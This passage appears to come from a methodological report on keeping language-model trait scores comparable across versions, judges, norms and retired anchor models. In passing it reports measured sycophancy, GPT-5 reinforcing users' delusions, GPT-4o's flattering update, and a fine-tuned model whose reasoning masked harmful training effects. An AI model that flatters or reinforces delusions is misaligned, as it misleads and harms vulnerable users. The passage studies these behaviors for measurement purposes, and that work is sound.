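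Keough acknowledges that the published confidence intervals are too narrow. They treat the responses as independent, although the same 350 prompts recur about 25 times each. Responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores (the ICC by prompt is 0.171), which lowers the effective sample size, just as related models do. The 8,830 responses provide about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, so the intervals should be about 2.3 times wider. Without extra instructions, sycophancy rose by 0.74 between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, with a published interval of 0.64 to 0.85. The corrected interval is roughly 0.5 to 1.0, still clearly above zero. A test that compared the generations prompt by prompt also found a difference. The small gap between Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 was not significant even before the correction.

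Other model families have also changed between versions. For each family, Findeis and colleagues calculated the largest difference between any two versions in strength, their pairwise measure. Some families were more stable than others. The changes they measured in ChatGPT matched users' reports that its personality had shifted.

### When the model behind a name changes

Successive Gemini generations have different names, but OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" can change while keeping the same name, because it is an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a large change under this alias. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared the results with a run of the same 14 opening prompts two months earlier.

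In August 2025, GPT-5's harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, outweighed its helpful behavior, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. By October the balance had reversed. GPT-4o was tested the same way both times, and its results stayed roughly the same. A change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models, so GPT-4o's stability suggests that GPT-5 itself had changed. The size of the reversal is less certain because GPT-5 graded these responses. When people graded the October conversations, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by only 2.6 to one.

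OpenAI also made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering in an April 2025 update, then reversed the update after a week of complaints. A tester who collected GPT-4o's answers that week would have recorded a sycophancy score that was out of date almost immediately.

Smaller changes are harder to separate from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks. They also measured how often a single version's answers changed when it was asked again, and found a rate of 2.8% for one model and 7.0% for the other. Only changes beyond this baseline count as evidence of drift.

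*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used a similar baseline, with two runs a day in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Over 25 days, the answers of Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus about presidential actions changed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On a single day, the same models differed from the others by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so each model's answers stayed a little closer to its own earlier answers than to those of its competitors. Political news during the campaign may have made the drift larger than usual.

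A fixed model ID offers some protection against shifting scores, but perhaps not completely. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's tendency to favor the option listed first shifted by 0.091 in seven weeks under one such ID. The amount of reasoning the model did before answering was even less stable. This could be version drift in the sense of *Auditing a Moving Target*, because a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the weights.

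The same researchers repeated identical prompts about moral dilemmas after a few days or weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. The models' average moral stance, on a scale from −1 to 1, moved by no more than 0.007, even for Luna, whose changed answers almost canceled out. On a single dilemma, though, a measure of Luna's bias toward answering "no" moved by 0.17, so a short test could show a change that a long one would not.

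Some models' trait scores hold steady for months. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the Big Five Inventory every two weeks for about four months. Its scores stayed stable even though the period covered two versions of the model.

A stable score doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice with a varying share of harmful examples. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior looked like that of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A tester who used only the default setting would have missed most of the change.

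### When the test changes

An AI judge doesn't have to be accurate to detect a change in a model, as long as its errors stay the same. If it scores a model's responses 0.3 points too high both times, the error cancels in the difference. If a new judge then scores them only 0.1 points too high, an unchanged model appears to drop by 0.2 points. Kaplan adds that even a constant judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

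Keough's audit includes a good example of a false trend. Gemini's sycophancy scores were higher than those of an outside judge, DeepSeek V3, by 0.56 points for Gemini 2.0 responses, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 and only 0.19 for Gemini 3.0. It looked as if the Gemini judge had become lenient toward its own generation. But the last figure combined 109 responses from the original batch, where the gap was 0.51, with 200 from a later batch, where it was 0.02:

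(109 × 0.51 + 200 × 0.02)/309 = 0.19

The original batch showed no trend. Keough also withdrew an apparent fall in the judge's consistency, from 0.88 to 0.49, because the lower figure came from a different judge's votes. The comparable figures were 0.81 and 0.84. The main results are still in some doubt because the software could switch to another judge and did not record which one scored each response. Keough found no sign of a switch in the scores but can't rule one out.

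The problem is worse when researchers combine scores from different studies. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) collected Big Five scores for 31 models released over five years and looked for trends by release date. The scores came from several questionnaires, sometimes given under different conditions. If testers moved to new questionnaires as new models appeared, a change in the questionnaire would look like a change in the models. The researchers recommend retesting all the models with the same prompts.

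A model's score can even depend on how testers access it. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT through its website and through the programming interface (API) that most researchers use. GPT-4o's harmful-behavior score was 7.40 on the website and 12.70 through the API, while GPT-5's was 2.26 and 1.95. GPT-4o ranked worse both ways, but its score was 3.3 times GPT-5's on the website and 6.5 times through the API.

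### Can new arrivals reorder old models?

New models can't change the order of the old ones on a single scale, because recalculating the mean and SD leaves the order of the raw scores intact. A model may fall from fifth to ninth because four newcomers score above it, but it stays ahead of every old model it beat before.

The order can change when a tester adds up standardized scores on two traits. Suppose Larch leads Alder by 10 raw points on patience and trails by 12 on bluntness, and both traits have an SD of 10. Larch's lead on the sum of the two z-scores is

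10/10 − 12/10 = −0.2

so Alder is ahead. If new models raise the SD for bluntness to 15 and leave the SD for patience at 10, the lead becomes

10/10 − 12/15 = 0.2

and Larch is ahead. In a pool of ten models, two newcomers would be enough: one 28 points above the mean for bluntness and one 28 below it, with patience scores 10 points on either side of that mean. Neither Larch nor Alder has changed. Dividing by the SD gives each trait a weight, and the newcomers have reduced the weight of bluntness.

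Some pairs of models in Zhao and colleagues' scores would swap ranks if the reference group changed. GPT-4.1 scores 0.92 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on responsible and 0.84 lower on energetic. If each score is divided by its SD among the earliest nine models (1.75 for responsible and 0.69 for energetic) and the two results are added, Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead by 0.70. With the SDs of the latest nine models (0.70 and 1.18), GPT-4.1 is ahead by 0.60.

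Repeating a factor analysis with new models in the pool can reorder the old ones on a single trait, because a factor score is a weighted sum and the new models can change the weights. Suppose a friendliness factor combines standardized counts of thanks and jokes. Larch scores 1.0 for thanks and −0.5 for jokes, while Alder scores 0.2 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 for thanks and 0.3 for jokes, Larch leads by 0.55 to 0.38. If jokes correlate more strongly with the factor's other features in the new pool, and the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, Alder leads by 0.56 to 0.10.

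The number of factors can change as well. When Zhao and colleagues left out software engineering tasks, their language features split into six factors instead of four, and the nearest match to the absolutist factor had a congruence of only 0.61. Without customer dialogue, there were three factors, and none matched the absolutist factor. These tests removed tasks, not models, but they show how much a weak factor can depend on the data. Scores on the more stable planful and deliberate factors should be safer to compare after a new analysis.

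Pairwise ratings can also reorder models because new releases change the mix of opponents. Suppose a judge finds Larch funnier than terse opponents 80% of the time but funnier than chatty ones only 30% of the time, while Alder wins 60% of its comparisons with both. If half of the opponents are terse, Larch wins 55% overall and ranks below Alder. If new releases raise the terse share to 80%, Larch wins 70% and takes the lead. Elo ratings rest on the assumption that the higher-rated of two models has the better chance against every opponent, under which this reversal couldn't happen. If new models reverse the order of two old ones by more than chance would, a single rating was not enough to describe them.

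### Would convergence make ranks less stable?

If developers copy each other's methods, their models may become more alike, but this wouldn't necessarily affect ranks. If every model becomes more planful by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same. But ranks become less stable if the gaps shrink and the measurement error doesn't.

In Larch's pool, each score has a standard error of 0.12 and the reliability is about 0.83. If the true differences between the models were half as large, the reliability would fall to about 0.56. A repeat of the test would put two models whose true scores are 0.2 apart in the wrong order about 12% of the time. With a gap of only 0.1, that would rise to about 28%, and T-scores would not show either change.

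Zhao and colleagues' scores don't show models converging overall. Between the earliest and latest versions from the nine developers, the spread narrowed on three factors and widened on the other three. The largest change was on the responsible factor, where the SD fell from 1.75 to 0.70. Almost all of that drop came from two early models with extreme scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other seven early models also have an SD of 0.70. With only nine models in each set, moderate changes in the spread could easily be due to chance.

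Stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes, but agreement on wrong answers doesn't mean their trait scores are closer together. Better evidence of convergence would come from giving the same personality test, with the same measurement error, to several generations of models from many developers. Keough made a narrower comparison of this kind, covering one trait in two generations of one developer's models. The gap between the Pro and Flash models shrank from 0.23 points in Gemini 2.5 to 0.06 in Gemini 3.0. That is some convergence, but two generations of one family can't show whether models in general are converging.

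## Keeping scores comparable over time

Whoever maintains a set of norms has to decide when to change the reference set. They can freeze it and score every later model against the same dated list, or use a rolling set and re-norm (recalculate the norms) whenever the list of current models changes. They can also publish both scores.

### What each choice gives up

Suppose the scores of the ten invented models from the caution example are frozen as the 2026 norms, with a mean of 4.10 and an SD of 0.294. In 2027 an update raises Larch's raw score from 3.9 to 4.1, but the models available that year have a mean of 4.30 and an SD of 0.25.

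| Year | Larch's raw score | T-score, frozen 2026 norms | T-score, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.9 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| 2027 | 4.1 | 50.0 | 42.0 |

Larch has become more cautious, but so have its competitors, and Larch is still less cautious than the average alternative. Readers need both sets of scores to see this. With only the scores against current models, they might think the update had made Larch less cautious, and the frozen scores don't show how Larch compares with current alternatives.

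The SAT, the US college admissions test, has used both kinds of norms. According to *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002), the test's makers at first reset the mean to 500 and the SD to 100 at each test date, so scores from different years were not comparable. This became unfair once there were two test dates a year, because students got lower scores if they took the test with a stronger group. The makers therefore fixed the verbal scale using the scores of the 10,654 students who took the test in April 1941.

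That scale lasted until 1995, long after the people taking the test had stopped resembling those students. By the end, the average was 424 for verbal and 478 for math, as Education Week (1994) reported, but many people assumed that both were still 500. A student who scored 450 on each was therefore above average in verbal and below average in math. The College Board, which runs the SAT, then moved both averages back to 500, using about 1,052,000 students from the class of 1990 as the new reference group.

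The new scale kept students in the same order, but critics accused the College Board of making the test easier, and researchers who followed long-term trends had to rethink some of their conclusions. To limit confusion, the College Board printed an "R" beside the new scores until 2001. Dorans argues that neither scale is the true one and that the choice depends on what users need.

The GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, reports both kinds of score. ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (2024) explains that a given score on the 130 to 170 scale represents about the same ability whenever someone earned it, while its percentile rank can change with the comparison group. That group consists of recent test-takers, and ETS (2025) moved the group's end date from June 2023 to June 2024. Reporting both scores would also suit model traits, since buyers want to know whether a model has changed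 and how it compares with the alternatives. The main drawback is the work needed to keep the fixed scale intact when the test changes.

### What IQ tests do about old norms

IQ tests set the average of their norm sample to 100 and the SD to 15. For about a century, Americans' performance on these tests rose by roughly three IQ points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. An old norm sample did worse than people do today, so old norms give people IQs that are too high. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that publishers usually re-norm their tests every 10 to 15 years. Between editions, US guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability recommend subtracting 0.3 points from a person's IQ for each year since the test was normed.

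The correction for old norms can affect whether a person may be executed in the United States. The Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002, and an IQ of about 70 or below is part of the usual diagnosis. The fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test, the WAIS-IV, had norms from 2007–2008. By the time the fifth edition appeared in 2024, the standard correction to a WAIS-IV score was almost five points.

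The publisher compared the editions directly by giving both to 186 people, about four weeks apart on average. The order varied so that practice would not always favor the same edition. The scores implied a rise of only 1.2 points a decade. Over 16 years, that would mean subtracting 1.9 points instead of 4.8, so a score of 73 on the old edition would become about 71 instead of 68. Winter and colleagues note that the sample was small and that practice may still have affected the results. Even so, the study shows that it is risky to correct scores by assuming a past trend has continued.

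Re-norming also makes scores drop suddenly. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* found in school records that children's IQs fell substantially when they moved from an older edition of the test to a newer one. Children who took the same edition again gained slightly. The researchers attribute the drop to the new norms, since the children's abilities had probably not declined.

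Norms for models can go out of date much faster than IQ norms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the "responsible" factor rose 15 T-score points between the earliest and latest sets of nine models, which is equivalent to about 23 IQ points. At three points a decade, IQ scores would take about 75 years to shift that much.

On the other hand, a tester can give an old model a new questionnaire as long as its weights survive and someone still runs them, while nobody can retest the students of 1941 as they were then. If each test starts in a fresh conversation, the model also won't have learned from earlier tests.

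### Linking two editions

Linking means converting scores from one test to the scale of another, and it requires the tests to have something in common. In one of the standard designs that Moses lists, two groups take different editions of a test, but both also answer a shared set of anchor items. The tester uses the anchor items to estimate how much the groups differ and to separate that difference from any difference between the editions.

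With language models, it is often simpler to share the test-takers. The maintainer chooses several anchor models, keeps them in successive reference sets, and gives them both editions. The conversion then takes three steps:

1. Estimate the stretch, A = SD of the anchors' old scores / SD of their new scores.
2. Estimate the shift, B = mean of their old scores − A × mean of their new scores.
3. Convert any other model's score: old-scale score = A × new score + B.

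Suppose the maintainer rewords the caution questionnaire and uses two invented anchor models, Hazel and Rowan:

| Anchor | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Rowan | 4.3 | 3.8 |

With two anchors, the ratio of the SDs equals the ratio of the gaps, so A = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and B = 3.7 − 0.75 × 3.0 = 1.45. Maple, a new model that has taken only the new edition, scores 3.4. On the old scale this is 0.75 × 3.4 + 1.45 = 4.0, which gives Maple a T-score of 46.6 against the frozen norms.

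Two anchors this close together would give an imprecise estimate. If each of the four scores had a standard error of 0.12, the stretch of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.27. Anchors twice as far apart would halve that error. The anchors should also come from different model families, in case one developer's models react unusually to the new wording.

The formulas give a result for any two sets of numbers, even if the tests measure different things. In 1942 the SAT's makers linked the math scale to the verbal one, and Dorans points out that such links depend on which group of people the makers use. Converting self-reported guardedness into human ratings of guardedness would be a similar mistake, because the two were almost unrelated in Contreras's pool.

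### How one changed anchor corrupts the conversion

Suppose Hazel and Rowan took the old edition in 2026 and the new one in 2027. Between the two tests, Rowan's developer made the model less cautious without changing its name, so it scores 3.4 on the new edition instead of 3.8. The maintainer doesn't know about the update and calculates A = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and B = 3.7 − 1.5 × 3.0 = −0.8.

| Score on new edition | Correct old-scale score | Correct T-score | Corrupted old-scale score | Corrupted T-score |
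|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 3.40 | 26.2 | 3.10 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 (Hazel) | 3.70 | 36.4 | 3.70 | 36.4 |
| 3.4 (Maple) | 4.00 | 46.6 | 4.30 | 56.8 |
| 3.8 | 4.30 | 56.8 | 4.90 | 77.2 |

Maple now looks more cautious than average instead of less. Every score is wrong except those that match Hazel's, and the errors grow with distance from Hazel's score. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that an error in the conversion can affect every test-taker's score.

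With only two anchors, the scores can't show that an anchor has changed, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. With three, the points would no longer fall on one line, which would show that something had changed, but not which model. With four, the three that still fit a line would identify the fourth as the likely problem, provided that only one had changed and the measurement error was small.

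A better safeguard is to give the anchors both editions in the same week. The updated Rowan would then score 4.0 on the old edition and 3.4 on the new one. Together with Hazel's scores, this gives the correct conversion, A = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and B = 1.45. The update doesn't affect the conversion because the same version of Rowan took both editions. The maintainer would also be able to notice the update from the drop in Rowan's old-edition score from 4.3 to 4.0. This safeguard works only if the old edition is intact, including any AI judge it used.

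### Benchmarks that already span generations

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. Although it doesn't measure personality, it has the same linking problem. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Benchmarks don't all cover the same models, so Epoch AI estimates their difficulty statistically from the models they share. Because it fits all the data together, an old model's score can shift slightly when new results arrive.

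A model whose score is fixed to anchor a scale has no error on that scale. In a table from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the anchor, GPT-5, scores exactly 150.00 with no interval, while Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.93 with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. GPT-5's measurement error instead becomes part of the uncertainty in the other models' scores.

The anchor's settings matter too. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the anchor was GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the later table gives 150.00 to GPT-5 at high effort. Unless a maintainer explains such a difference, readers can't tell whether the scale changed or only the anchor's label did.

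Anchor items can do the same job. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a test built on a bank of items with known difficulties. It uses the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability θ and an item's difficulty β:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

If a model is too strong or too weak for the existing items, the software generates new ones near the limit of the model's ability. A reference panel of models then answers the new items, and their answers place the items on the existing scale. A caution questionnaire could work similarly, where θ is the model's caution and β is how strongly a statement describes caution.

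The scale needs fixed items or models because adding 1 to every θ and every β would leave all the predictions unchanged. *Polyrating* (2024) describes the same problem in ratings from paired comparisons. If Larch has an Elo rating of 1,000 one year and 1,050 the next, the increase can't be interpreted unless the two scales share a fixed reference point.

Some benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists GPT-4-0314, a version from March 2023, as its opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 models as the opponent and found that the choice can affect the ranking. It measured how well each ranking agreed with one based on all possible pairs, where 1 means the same order. Agreement was 0.957 with the middling Gemma 3 27B as the opponent and 0.818 with o3, the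 strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

An opponent that starts in the middle will end up near the bottom if later models keep improving. The same could happen with a trait such as brevity. If new models became much terser, nearly all of them would beat an old opponent, and the comparison would no longer distinguish them from one another. The maintainer would then have to introduce a new opponent and link the two scales.

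Another method is to keep the original records and score them again. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, adds models to its leaderboards almost daily. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two changes to its behavioral scores in the autumn of 2026. One score had measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, so agents got no credit for avoiding failures. It now counts failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. Arena said it would recalculate older scores with the new method and publish them, which should make old and new scores comparable.

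### When developers retire the anchors

Most commercial models don't stay available for long. The table combines dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI. Each model's time available starts from the date in its ID, which may differ slightly from its release date.

| Model | Retirement date | Approximate time available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2026 | 12 months | nearly 4 months |
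| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialized versions, but previews sometimes get only about two weeks. After the retirement date, the developer's standard service no longer accepts requests to the model. Other cloud platforms may keep Claude models available longer, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access to a model after its shutdown.

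Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the ECI's two anchors, in October 2025, and the other, GPT-5, is about to be retired. Their existing results can still fix the scale, but most outsiders won't be able to run either model on a new benchmark. New benchmarks will have to connect to the old ones through other models, and each extra link adds error.

Developers also retire the models used as judges. EQ-Bench 3 uses scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to report how warm, assertive or moralizing models are compared with one another. That model has since been retired, so testers can no longer use it to score new responses through Anthropic's own service. If they kept the old responses, they can have a new judge score them and use the results to link the two judges' scores. Stored responses don't help when the questions change, because the old models never answered the new questions.

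Even a model that is still available may no longer accept the original settings. Anthropic's API version of October 2026 removed temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Requests that include it return an error, so a tester who originally set the temperature to zero can't repeat the test exactly with that version.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models, and hopes to make some past models available again. Keeping the weights makes later re-testing possible, but for now outsiders have no way to do it. A maintainer who uses closed-weight models as anchors should therefore test them on the new edition as soon as the developer announces a retirement date.

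Open-weight models avoid this problem, since anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running them. But they may not resemble the leading closed models. Epoch AI puts the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, at 152.7 on the ECI (interval 149.0 to 159.7). ProPakistani, a news site, reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro around the same time.

A link between trait scales fails if the new edition affects the anchors and the other models differently. A gap in ability alone doesn't break it. Suppose a maintainer balances a questionnaire on which agreement always raised the score. If the open-weight anchors' tendency to agree had added 0.5 points to their scores, converting new scores to the old scale would add 0.5 for every model. A closed model whose tendency to agree had added only 0.2 would then score 0.3 too high. This is a realistic danger, because Meyer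 and colleagues found stronger response bias in the open-weight models they tested. Using both open-weight and closed anchors would let the maintainer check whether the two groups give the same conversion.

### What a published score should state

A raw score lets readers apply other norms or a fixed limit later, and the reference set's mean and SD let them reproduce the standardized score. ETS publishes the mean and SD for the GRE, with the number of test-takers and the dates. A list of the reference models and their families lets readers see whether one developer dominates the norms.

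The report also needs the model's full ID and settings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) had to split "GPT-4" into March and June versions on its leaderboard. Epoch AI's tables give the release date, an interval for the score, and a version ID that often includes the reasoning setting.

Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, which it calls the "rank spread". A complete entry for Larch might look like this:

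| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Larch 2, fixed ID ending in 20260914 |
| Settings | default reasoning effort, no system prompt or persona |
| Test | caution questionnaire, first edition, one statement per conversation, November 2–6, 2026 |
| Raw score | 3.90 out of 5, standard error 0.12 |
| Reference set | ten listed tuned models, tested in November 2026, mean 4.10, SD 0.294 |
| Families | six: two with three models each and four with one |
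| T-score | 43.2, with a 95% interval of about 35 to 51 |
| Rank | eighth of ten, possibly fourth to tenth |

The T-score's interval covers only the error in measuring Larch. A claim about a wider population of models should also allow for the uncertainty in the norms. The mean of ten unrelated models has a standard error of about 3.2 T-score points.
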